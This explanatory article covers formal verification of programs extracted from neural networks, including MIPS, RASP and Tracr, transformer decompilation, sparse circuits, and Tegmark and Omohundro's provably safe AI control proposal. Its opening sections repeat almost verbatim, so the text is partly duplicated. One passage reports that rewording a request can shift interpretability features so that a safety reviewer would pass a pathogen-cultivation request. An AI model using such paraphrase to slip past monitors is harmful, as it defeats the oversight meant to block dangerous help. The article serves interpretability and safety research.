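# Formal verification of programs extracted from neural networks

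## What does it mean to verify a program extracted from a neural network?

Formal verification of programs extracted from neural networks is a line of AI safety research that combines two older fields. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned by studying its internal parts. Formal verification proves mathematically that software behaves as intended on every input in a stated range. The combined approach is to recover the learned algorithm, write it as ordinary code, and prove the code correct.

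Engineers choose a neural network's structure and training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers. The finished network has no source code that a reviewer could read for errors, and testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A proof about a program extracted from the network would cover every input, but it might not hold for the network itself. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in determining whether it does.

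### A network, a circuit and a four-line program

A neural network M is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by constants called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights.

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of block $k$ as two additions:

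$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

$H_k$, called the residual stream, holds one vector per token. Every part of the network reads from it and adds its result back. The attention step moves information between tokens through several attention heads. Each head computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for every earlier token, and copies the "values" of the tokens whose keys fit best. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each token separately, through units called neurons. After the last block, the network turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

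Anyone with a neural network's weights can run it, but few can explain what the network is computing. A typical MLP neuron responds to many unrelated inputs, so examining neurons one at a time explains little.

One small task shows what an explanation might look like. A line of Python code has opened a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the network must choose the mark that closes it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then looked for the parts that do this task. An optimiser searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when the rest were frozen at their average activation (a form of ablation). After some further pruning by hand, 12 nodes (such as single neurons and attention channels) and 9 edges (the nonzero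 weights that connect them) remained.

The first MLP layer computes two signals. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. This raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

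These few parts, with the rest of the network removed or held fixed, form a circuit, C. A programmer who understood the circuit could write the same idea as an extracted program, P:

```python
def closing_quote(text):
    for character in reversed(text):
        if character in ('"', "'"):
            return character
```

One way to extract such a program is to write it by hand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction for small networks and produced Python code.

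### Specifications, proofs and solvers

Whether the four-line program is correct depends on what it should do and which texts it will be given. The specification is a precise statement of the behaviour to be proven, which here is that the answer equals the mark that opened the string. The domain, D, is the set of inputs over which the claim holds. The program is always right if D contains only texts with exactly one quotation mark, but if D also contains the unfinished string `"it's`, the program wrongly returns the apostrophe for that input. A claim of correctness is therefore incomplete without a domain, and if the domain is narrow, the claim may be true but not very useful.

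In this toy case the specification and the program are nearly identical, but usually they differ. One task in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is to write code that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of bits. The specification requires the result to be a valid list of bits whose numerical value equals the sum of the two inputs' values. It leaves the code to determine how to carry a one from column to column. A proof shows that the code meets the specification for every pair of valid lists, which no amount of testing could do. Bursuc and colleagues cite Shellshock, a security hole in the Bash shell that went undiscovered for 25 years.

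Some verification tools rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Researchers give the solver the negation of the claim they want to prove. In the quotation mark example, they ask whether D contains any text on which the program and the circuit disagree. If the solver establishes that the constraints have no solution, this proves that the two agree everywhere in D. If it finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, a specific text on which the claim fails.

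A verifier may also return "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it eventually settles every claim. A sound but incomplete verifier can be trusted when it certifies a claim, but an "unknown" result is little evidence either way. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a small network trained to close quotation marks and brackets. He tried to prove that slight disturbances to the last residual vector would never change the network's choice. On 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, the result was "unknown" because a disturbance could cross from one branch of a piecewise formula into another, which the proof method could not handle. Somani found no input on which the choice actually changed.

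With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks each step. People have used such tools to verify serious software. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) mentions the C compiler CompCert and the seL4 operating-system kernel, and attributes the rarity of verified software to the expert labour that each required.

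### Three claims between the network and the specification

The chain from network to specification runs M, C, P, specification, and each link is a claim that needs its own support. Somani's notation makes them exact. Let $T$ be the set of candidate answers, here the two quotation marks, and let $F_t(x)$ be the logit that a network or circuit $F$ gives to candidate $t$ on input $x$. The choice that $F$ makes is

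$$d_T(F,x) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{t \in T} F_t(x)$$

With $S(x,y)$ standing for "answer $y$ is acceptable on input $x$", the claims are these.

| Claim | What must hold for every $x$ in $D$ |
|---|---|
| C matches M | $d_T(C,x) = d_T(M,x)$ |
| P matches C | $P(x) = d_T(C,x)$ |
| P meets the specification | $S(x, P(x))$ |

If all three hold over the same domain, then by substitution the network's own choice meets the specification there. This conclusion covers only the two tokens in $T$. The network might still give a higher logit to a third token, such as another letter of the string.

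Gao and colleagues use experiments to support the claim that C matches M. Their circuits still perform the task when everything outside them is set to its average value, and the network does much worse when the circuit's own nodes are ablated. They are confident that their network uses this mechanism to close strings on the task, but they acknowledge that this kind of ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness (how closely the circuit matches the network). The experiments are good evidence that C matches M, but they don't prove it over a domain. Somani warns that circuits selected only for agreeing with P may perform the task without being the mechanism that the original network uses.

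P can pass every test that was run and still differ from C. In one of Somani's experiments, a candidate program agreed with the circuit on all the examples used to select it. A solver then found a three-symbol input, `!"!`, for which the program chose the double quotation mark and the circuit chose the single one. The program's answer seems better, so a proof that the program closes strings correctly could have been true of the program but false of the circuit.

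Sometimes a program is extracted accurately but the network's algorithm is flawed. Gao and colleagues also studied how a network determines whether to close a nested list with two brackets or a flat one with a single bracket. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the whole text, so the signal weakens in a long list. The researchers predicted from this that the full network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. A faithful copy of the circuit would average too, so an attempt to prove it correct for lists of every length would produce a counterexample. I would count that as a success for extraction, since the failed proof would reveal a real fault in the network.

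## What does it mean to verify a program extracted from a neural network?

Formal verification of programs extracted from neural networks is a line of AI safety research that combines two older fields, mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned by studying its internal parts. Formal verification proves mathematically that software behaves as intended on every input in a stated range. The plan is to recover the learned algorithm, write it as ordinary code, and prove the code correct.

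Engineers choose a neural network's structure and training procedure, and training sets its millions or billions of numbers. The network has no source code for its behaviour that a reviewer could check for errors, and testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A proof about a program extracted from the network would cover every input in the range the proof specifies. That proof might not hold for the network itself, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in establishing whether it does.

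### A network, a circuit and a four-line program

A neural network, M for short, is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by constants called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights.

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of block $k$ as two additions:

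$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

$H_k$, which researchers call the residual stream, holds one vector per token. Every part of the network reads from it and adds its result back in. The attention step moves information between tokens through several attention heads. Each head computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for each token so far, and copies over the "values" of the tokens whose keys fit best. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each token separately, through units called neurons. After the last block, the network turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

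Anyone with a neural network's weights can run its calculation, but few can explain what the calculation does. A typical MLP neuron responds to many unrelated inputs, so examining neurons one at a time explains little.

One small task shows what an explanation might look like. The network must close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then looked for the parts that perform this task. An optimiser searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well when the rest were frozen at their average activation (a form of ablation). Further pruning by hand left 12 nodes (such as single neurons and attention channels) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights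 that connect them).

The mechanism starts in the first MLP layer, which computes two signals. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

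These few parts, with the rest of the network removed or held fixed, form a circuit, C. A programmer who understood the circuit could write the same idea as an extracted program, P:

```python
def closing_quote(text):
    for character in reversed(text):
        if character in ('"', "'"):
            return character
```

One way to extract a program from a neural network is to write it by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this process in *Opening the AI black box*, turning learned algorithms into Python code.

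### Specifications, proofs and solvers

Whether the four-line program is correct depends on what it should do and which texts it will be given. The specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that a proof must establish. Here, it requires the answer to equal the mark that opened the string. The domain, D, is the set of inputs the claim covers. If D contains only texts with exactly one quotation mark, the program is always right. If D also contains the unfinished string `"it's`, the same program returns the apostrophe for that input, which is wrong. A claim of correctness is therefore incomplete without a domain, and a claim with a narrow domain may be true but not very useful.

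In this toy case the specification and the program are nearly identical, but usually they differ. One task in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is to write code that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of bits. The specification requires the result to be a valid list of bits whose numerical value equals the sum of the two inputs' values. It leaves the method of carrying a one from column to column to the code. A proof then shows that the code meets those conditions for every pair of valid lists, which testing could not do. Bursuc and colleagues cite Shellshock, a security hole in the Bash shell that went undiscovered for 25 years.

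Some verification tools use an SMT solver, software that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To prove a claim, a researcher uses the solver to check whether the claim's opposite is possible. For the quotation marks, this means checking whether D contains any text on which the program and the circuit disagree. If the solver establishes that the constraints have no solution, this proves that the two agree everywhere in D. If it finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample, a specific text on which the claim fails.

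A verifier may also return "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it eventually settles every claim. When a sound but incomplete verifier certifies a claim, the claim is true, but a claim it fails to certify may be either true or false. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a small network trained to close quotation marks and brackets, and tried to prove that slight disturbances to the last residual vector would never change the network's choice. On 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, the verifier returned "unknown" because a disturbance could cross from one branch of a piecewise formula into another, which the proof method could not handle. Somani found no input on which the choice actually changed.

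With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks each step. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) mentions the C compiler CompCert and the seL4 operating-system kernel as software verified with such tools, and says that verified software remains rare because these projects require so much expert labour.

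### Three claims between the network and the specification

The chain from network to specification runs M, C, P, specification, and each link is a claim that needs its own support. Somani's notation makes them exact. Let $T$ be the set of candidate answers, here the two quotation marks, and let $F_t(x)$ be the logit that a network or circuit $F$ gives to candidate $t$ on input $x$. The choice that $F$ makes is

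$$d_T(F,x) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{t \in T} F_t(x)$$

With $S(x,y)$ standing for "answer $y$ is acceptable on input $x$", the claims are these.

| Claim | What must hold for every $x$ in $D$ |
|---|---|
| C matches M | $d_T(C,x) = d_T(M,x)$ |
| P matches C | $P(x) = d_T(C,x)$ |
| P meets the specification | $S(x, P(x))$ |

If all three hold over the same domain, the network's own choice meets the specification there, by substitution. This conclusion covers only the choice between the two tokens in $T$. The three premises do not rule out the network giving a higher logit than either to a third token, such as another letter of the string.

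Gao and colleagues use experiments to support the claim that C matches M. Their circuits still perform the task when everything outside them is fixed at its average value, and the network does much worse when the researchers ablate the circuit's nodes. They are confident that their network uses this mechanism to close strings on the task, but they concede that this kind of ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, or how closely the circuit matches the network. The experiments are good evidence, but they do not prove that C matches M over a domain. Somani warns that circuits selected only for agreeing with P may perform the task without being the mechanism that the original network uses.

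The program P can fail to match the circuit C even after passing every test it was given. In one of Somani's experiments, a candidate program agreed with the circuit on every example used to select it. A solver then found a three-symbol input, consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, for which the program chose the double quotation mark and the circuit chose the single one. The program's answer appears to be the better one, so a proof that the program closes strings correctly could have been true of the program and false of the circuit.

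Sometimes the extraction is accurate but the algorithm is bad. Gao and colleagues also studied how a network decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it is nested, two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the whole text, so the signal weakens as the list gets longer. The researchers predicted from this that the full network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. A program that copied the circuit faithfully would also average the signal, so an attempt to prove it correct for lists of every length would turn up a counterexample. Because the extraction was accurate, that counterexample would reveal a real fault in the network.

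### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose a plan for controlling advanced AI that includes extraction. They would let a neural network learn a task, extract what it has learned as code, prove that the code meets a specification, and then run only the code. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI systems. The finished software would be proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula. Such a program comes with a proof that it obeys some policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so there is no need to trust whoever wrote it. *BlockCert* (2025) adapts the idea on a smaller scale, attaching checkable certificates to pieces extracted from transformers.

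Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the network with conventional code after training, because they regard the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify easily and think networks are useful mainly for learning. A network is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a weight produces a small, computable change in the error, so training can improve the weights step by step. A search through all possible Python programs can't be guided this way. Once training has ended, the network is one parallel calculation among many possible ones, and they expect conventional code to match its performance. This is the most speculative part of their case. They cite simple tasks, such as low-dimensional interpolation, where older methods beat networks, but no large network that anyone has replaced in this way. A forum reply, *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, accepts that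 the plan seems possible in principle but objects that the algorithms people could extract were still very simple.

Their argument about proofs is stronger. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding one may take an enormous search. Checking one is quick, and a checker for the proof language Metamath fits in 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system can therefore write both the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker. The search also shrinks if a proof splits into parts. Finding two separate proofs of length $n$ requires searching about $2^n + 2^n$ candidates, instead of $2^{2n}$ for a single proof of length $2n$. For $n = 20$, that is roughly two million candidates instead of a trillion.

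Results since 2023 have supported them on this point. Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on what they call vericoding, which means writing both code and a proof that it meets a given specification. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in the Rust-based tool Verus and 82% in Dafny, a language that relies on SMT solvers. Yao, working under Tegmark, then reached 95.0% on a set of 423 Lean specifications by allowing GPT-5.4 up to 50 calls on each. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) reports that a general coding agent proved every lemma it was given in the proof assistant Coq, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. Older results were far worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 wrote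 correct code for 72.6% of tasks but completed the proof end to end for only 4.9%. All of these figures concern whether code meets a specification, not whether a program matches the network it was extracted from.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from the worst case. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that a safety property with no proof must have some way of failing, which a capable enough hostile AI may find. But failing to find a proof does not show that the property can fail. A true property of a finite computer does have a proof, since one could in principle check the computer state by state, but that proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. Safety properties are also hard to state, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with modest ones, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a wider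 programme in which the verifier also needs a world model, a formal description of the system's surroundings.

The 2023 paper leaves open whether a network would write out its own knowledge as code or a second AI system with full access to the weights would extract it. Tegmark and Omohundro feared that the first option, self-export, would require human-level AI and so come too late. Tegmark has since come to view it more favorably, and conjectures in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. In *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) describes self-export into verified code as the ultimate challenge for interpretability, so it remains an aim.

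### Replacing the network or explaining it

In this proposal the program replaces the network. Somebody who needed to close quotation marks, for example, could run the four lines of Python instead of the transformer. For safety, it is then enough to prove that P meets the specification. Whether P matches M still matters, because a program that missed half of what the network had learned would be a poor substitute, but ordinary testing can measure that, and a mismatch would not invalidate the proof. However, the specification must cover everything that matters, since the proof gives no assurance about behaviour it leaves out.

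Other researchers keep the network running and use the program, or some other readable stand-in, to explain it. A proof about P then applies to the running network only if P matches C and C matches M on the inputs the network will actually receive. Ladner and Althoff show how this can fail in replacement networks, which are sparse networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model so that people can read its features. On one sentence, the strongest features concerned cultivating a pathogen, and a safety reviewer would have blocked the request. After a small rewording that kept the meaning, and with the model unchanged, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, and the same reviewer would have let the request pass. Some of this instability may come from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

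Showing that an extracted program explains a network therefore requires more proof than showing that it can replace the network, and the proofs are harder to get. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods for certifying a whole model or a circuit inside it are still limited to small models because they scale badly to modern transformers.

Somani's largest experiment falls between the two uses. In a network the size of GPT-2 small, Somani replaces the part of an attention head that computes the attention weights with a short program and keeps the rest of the network. Somani then proves properties of the resulting quotation-mark circuit over 1,280 listed prompts. The proof applies to the rebuilt network, and Somani does not claim that the original's attention ran the same program.

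## How is a program extracted from a trained network?

Someone who understands a circuit can write its program by hand, but understanding one is slow work. Gao and colleagues spent about a working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, all from small networks doing simple tasks. Other researchers have tried to automate the work. Every method discards something when converting weights to code, and most researchers check the resulting program by testing it against the network, which doesn't prove that the two match.

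### From hidden states to Python

Michaud and colleagues built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) for recurrent networks, an older and simpler design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers, from each item to the next:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current input, $h_i$ is the hidden state, $y_i$ is the output, and $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs. If MIPS finds a formula for $f$ and another for $g$, the two formulas together define the program.

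MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task. It trains each candidate shape from five random starting points and accepts the shape only if one of the five resulting networks gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples.

MIPS then simplifies the weights. They usually look random after training, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For instance, multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix doesn't change the output if the neighbouring weights undo the multiplication. MIPS chooses matrices that turn many of the weights into zeros and ones, and rounds any weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer. In a program that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the simplification makes the five variables start at zero and hold those five numbers. Without it, they start at values such as 198 and 483, and the program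 updates them with complicated sums.

Next, MIPS replaces the continuous hidden state with bits or integers. In a network trained to add two binary numbers column by column, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, which here are the output bit and the carry bit. MIPS tries every way of matching bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For $b$ bits there are $(2^b)!$ ways, which is 24 for two bits and about 21 trillion for four.

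In other tasks the hidden states form a grid, with each point at $h = Ak + b$ for some list of integers $k$. Here $A$ stretches and tilts the grid and $b$ shifts it. In one dimension, MIPS finds the grid from the greatest common divisor of the gaps between points. The gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the points stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, with $A = 1.5$ and $b = 0.2$.

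Once the hidden state is discrete, $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, and the last step is to find a short formula for each. In the addition network, $f$ takes two hidden bits and two input bits, so its table has sixteen rows. A formula for bits always exists, because one can list the rows whose answer is 1 and join them with "or". For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula, then searches by brute force through expressions of up to six symbols, testing each on 100 data points. If the search finds nothing, MIPS still prints a program, but one that gives wrong answers.

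The formulas go into a Python template that contains the loop. With clearer variable names and a shorter layout, the addition program is:

```python
def add(s, t):
    carry, result = 0, []
    for x, y in zip(s, t):
        result.append(carry ^ x ^ y)
        carry = carry + x + y > 1
    return result
```

The symbol `^` means exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program is the standard ripple-carry adder. The network learned it from examples of correct sums alone, and MIPS recovered it from the network. The original code loops ten times because the training lists had ten bits.

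### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into a new list, and it solved 32. They counted a task as solved only if the Python program was 100% accurate. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time, example lists from the same tasks and three attempts at each. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. This result dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models. GPT-4 Turbo was not given any network's weights, so the test compares two ways of finding a program from examples.

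Michaud and colleagues kept only the tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so all 30 unsolved cases were failures of extraction. MIPS extracted a program for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and for a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed on running minimums and maximums and on balanced parentheses.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons MIPS fails to extract a program. In some networks the hidden states nearly form a grid, but noise puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table, and no short formula fits the table with those errors, though a person can often still see the intended formula. Other networks, such as those trained to find the most common number in a list, store information in continuous variables, which MIPS cannot represent.

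Rounding can also make a successful program behave differently from its network. The program discards each hidden state's exact position within its cluster. If small errors build up over a long list, the network's state could drift into the wrong cluster while the program's bits stay exact. Michaud and colleagues tested whether the network and the program agree but did not prove it. Both gave the right answers on the test examples, but this doesn't establish what the network would do on longer lists.

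The largest hidden state needed for any of the 62 tasks had 81 numbers. Michaud and colleagues list transformers and much larger networks as future work.

### RASP and transformers designed to match it

A transformer has no single hidden state that passes from item to item, so a program extracted from one needs different building blocks. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language, provides them. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) recounts that Weiss and colleagues proposed RASP in 2021 so that people could reason about transformers as symbolic programs.

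A RASP program starts from two built-in variables, the tokens and their positions. For each position, a "select" operation picks which earlier positions to read from, such as the one just before it or every position holding the same token. An "aggregate" operation then collects a value from the selected positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head. Elementwise operations, which change the value at each position separately, correspond to an MLP.

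The Tracr compiler turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, so researchers already know the network's algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such networks are unusual because they contain only the parts the program needs, and each attention head either selects a position or ignores it, whereas an ordinary head gives positions varying amounts of attention.

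Friedman and colleagues (2023) introduced Transformer Programs, which are transformers trained from scratch by the usual gradient methods but allowed only weights that correspond to a valid program. Variables must take values from a fixed set of categories, and attention must either select a position or ignore it. After training, the network can be converted directly into readable code.

The program therefore matches the network by design, which is a stronger guarantee than any test could give. However, the method restricts how the network is trained, so it does not work on existing networks, and its constraints may not suit a task that needs continuous values or diffuse attention.

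Neural decompiling tries to reverse Tracr's compilation by using a second neural network to predict the source program from the compiled transformer's weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) cites three attempts to recover programs from Tracr's output, including a neural decompiler by Thurnherr and Riesen (2024). The predicted program is not guaranteed to be correct. Researchers can compare it with the true source program only because they compiled the transformer themselves.

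Success on compiled transformers may not carry over to ordinary ones, whose weights look very different. Even producing a realistic test case is hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes retraining 30 candidate models, each based on a compiled program, to make their weights look more like those of normally trained networks. Only 8 passed a check that they still reproduced the program's behaviour.

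### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues start from small transformers trained in the standard way. They rewrite the whole network as a program and then cut the program down.

The rewriting uses their own dialect, D-RASP, in which attention is a weighted average, as it is in a real transformer. The input vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token part and a position part, $E\,\mathrm{token}(i) + P\,\mathrm{pos}(i)$. Here $\mathrm{token}(i)$ and $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ are lists of zeros with a single 1 marking which token or position it is, and $E$ and $P$ are the network's embedding matrices. An attention head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ scores position $s$ from position $i$ by multiplying two such sums, which expands into four terms:

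$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{token}(i)^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\,\mathrm{token}(s) \;+\; \mathrm{token}(i)^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\,\mathrm{pos}(s) \\
+\;&\mathrm{pos}(i)^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\,\mathrm{token}(s) \;+\; \mathrm{pos}(i)^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\,\mathrm{pos}(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each term becomes one "select" line of the program. Unlike $Q$ and $K$, the matrices in brackets are readable, because every row and column stands for a particular token or position. One entry might give how strongly the token "7" attends to the token "9". Repeating the expansion layer by layer covers the whole network.

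Transformers contain a step called layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program computes exactly what the network computes if dividing by a fixed constant instead would give the same result. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, if at all.

The exact program is also too long to read, because its length grows exponentially with the network's size. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Huang and colleagues therefore remove every line that barely affects the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations such as "the key equals the query". Both programs were reduced to equivalent three-line versions that count how often each character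 occurs and favour the most common one.

Another program copies a string in which no token repeats. Suppose the string is "k m p" and the network has just written "k". The first operation labels each position with the token before it, so "m" is labeled "k". The second finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token there, "m". Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models, and the pipeline recovered it automatically.

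Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers on strings of up to about 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, at least some networks still worked on the longer strings, and the researchers could decompile these. Networks that failed on longer strings, as all of them did on three further tasks, resisted decompiling. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules such as balanced brackets, the researchers extracted programs from 9 of the 14 networks that worked on longer strings and from none of the 3 that failed.

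Huang and colleagues conclude that networks generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program, and that decompilation fails when they have not. The results generally fit this explanation, but five networks generalised and still did not decompile. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in at least one of them, a network trained on brackets nested up to three deep. Networks trained on depths of two, four and twelve all yielded programs, so the depth-three network may well have learned a short program that the method missed.

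A successfully decompiled program can match the network less closely than the exact translation it started from. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that counts, on at least 90% of randomly sampled strings. This test is the only check on the effects of pruning and altered normalisation, since the theorem applies only to the translation. An accepted program could still disagree with its network on one string in ten, so a proof about the program would not establish how the network behaves on those strings.

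The pruned programs are short enough to analyse. If its values are rounded and its constants are limited in certain ways, a D-RASP program that ignores position is equivalent to one in C-RASP, a counting dialect to which researchers have applied model checking. Huang and colleagues have not tried their method on language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, but that it may contain smaller programs for particular tasks.

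### Training networks to have smaller circuits

Pruning after training only helps if a small part of the network is enough to perform the task. Gao and colleagues change the training to make such a part more likely. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

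On 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted Python code equally well. In one task, the correct next token is `.add` if a variable called `current` began as a set and `+=` if it began as a string. The network finds the type using two attention heads, whose steps a programmer could write as a dictionary lookup. The first head copies the variable's name onto the token that gave it its value. The later head uses the name to find that token again and retrieve the type.

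In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training and running their sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as it does for dense models of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect the approach to produce a frontier model.

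A sparse model might still help explain an existing dense one. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The result suggests that the two models represent the quotation mark in corresponding ways, though it doesn't show that they run the same algorithm.

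Sparse training produces circuits, which someone still has to translate into code. Pruning discards everything outside the circuit, and the evidence that the circuit matches the network is only experimental.

### Replacing attention heads with Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) work on larger models by extracting much less from each. Their programs predict only which tokens an attention head attends to. The values the head copies and all the MLPs remain neural.

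For each attention head, Hayes and colleagues record its attention on simple children's stories and summarise the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt for a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. The model then writes a Python function that takes the text and predicts the full attention pattern. They score the overlap between the predicted and true patterns by comparing the two weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

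The language model can revise its function once, after seeing where the function did best and worst. Hayes and colleagues produced 1,664 programs in this way, one for every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, for about $150. They then matched each head with the best-fitting program in the collection. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, that program had been written for a different head.

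The fit is far from exact. For GPT-2, Hayes and colleagues report an average overlap of 69% in their main text and 61% in an appendix. They also replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16% on average. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower scores on six question-answering benchmarks, which Hayes and colleagues take to mean that the programs capture almost everything those heads do.

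Their own comparison with deletion weakens that conclusion. When they removed the same heads from GPT-2 instead of replacing them with programs, the benchmark scores were nearly the same as with the programs until about half the heads were gone. In TinyLlama, the scores stayed close up to about a third. Many of the best-fitting programs attend to the first token of the text, a pattern common in heads that contribute little. If a model does equally well without a head, we can't tell from its benchmark score whether the program describes that head correctly.

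Perplexity on the children's stories is a more sensitive test. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level Hayes and colleagues tried, so the programs do carry some of the heads' function. In TinyLlama, this advantage appeared only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Inserting programs of the wrong type raised perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, which shows that a bad attention pattern can do far more harm than a missing one.

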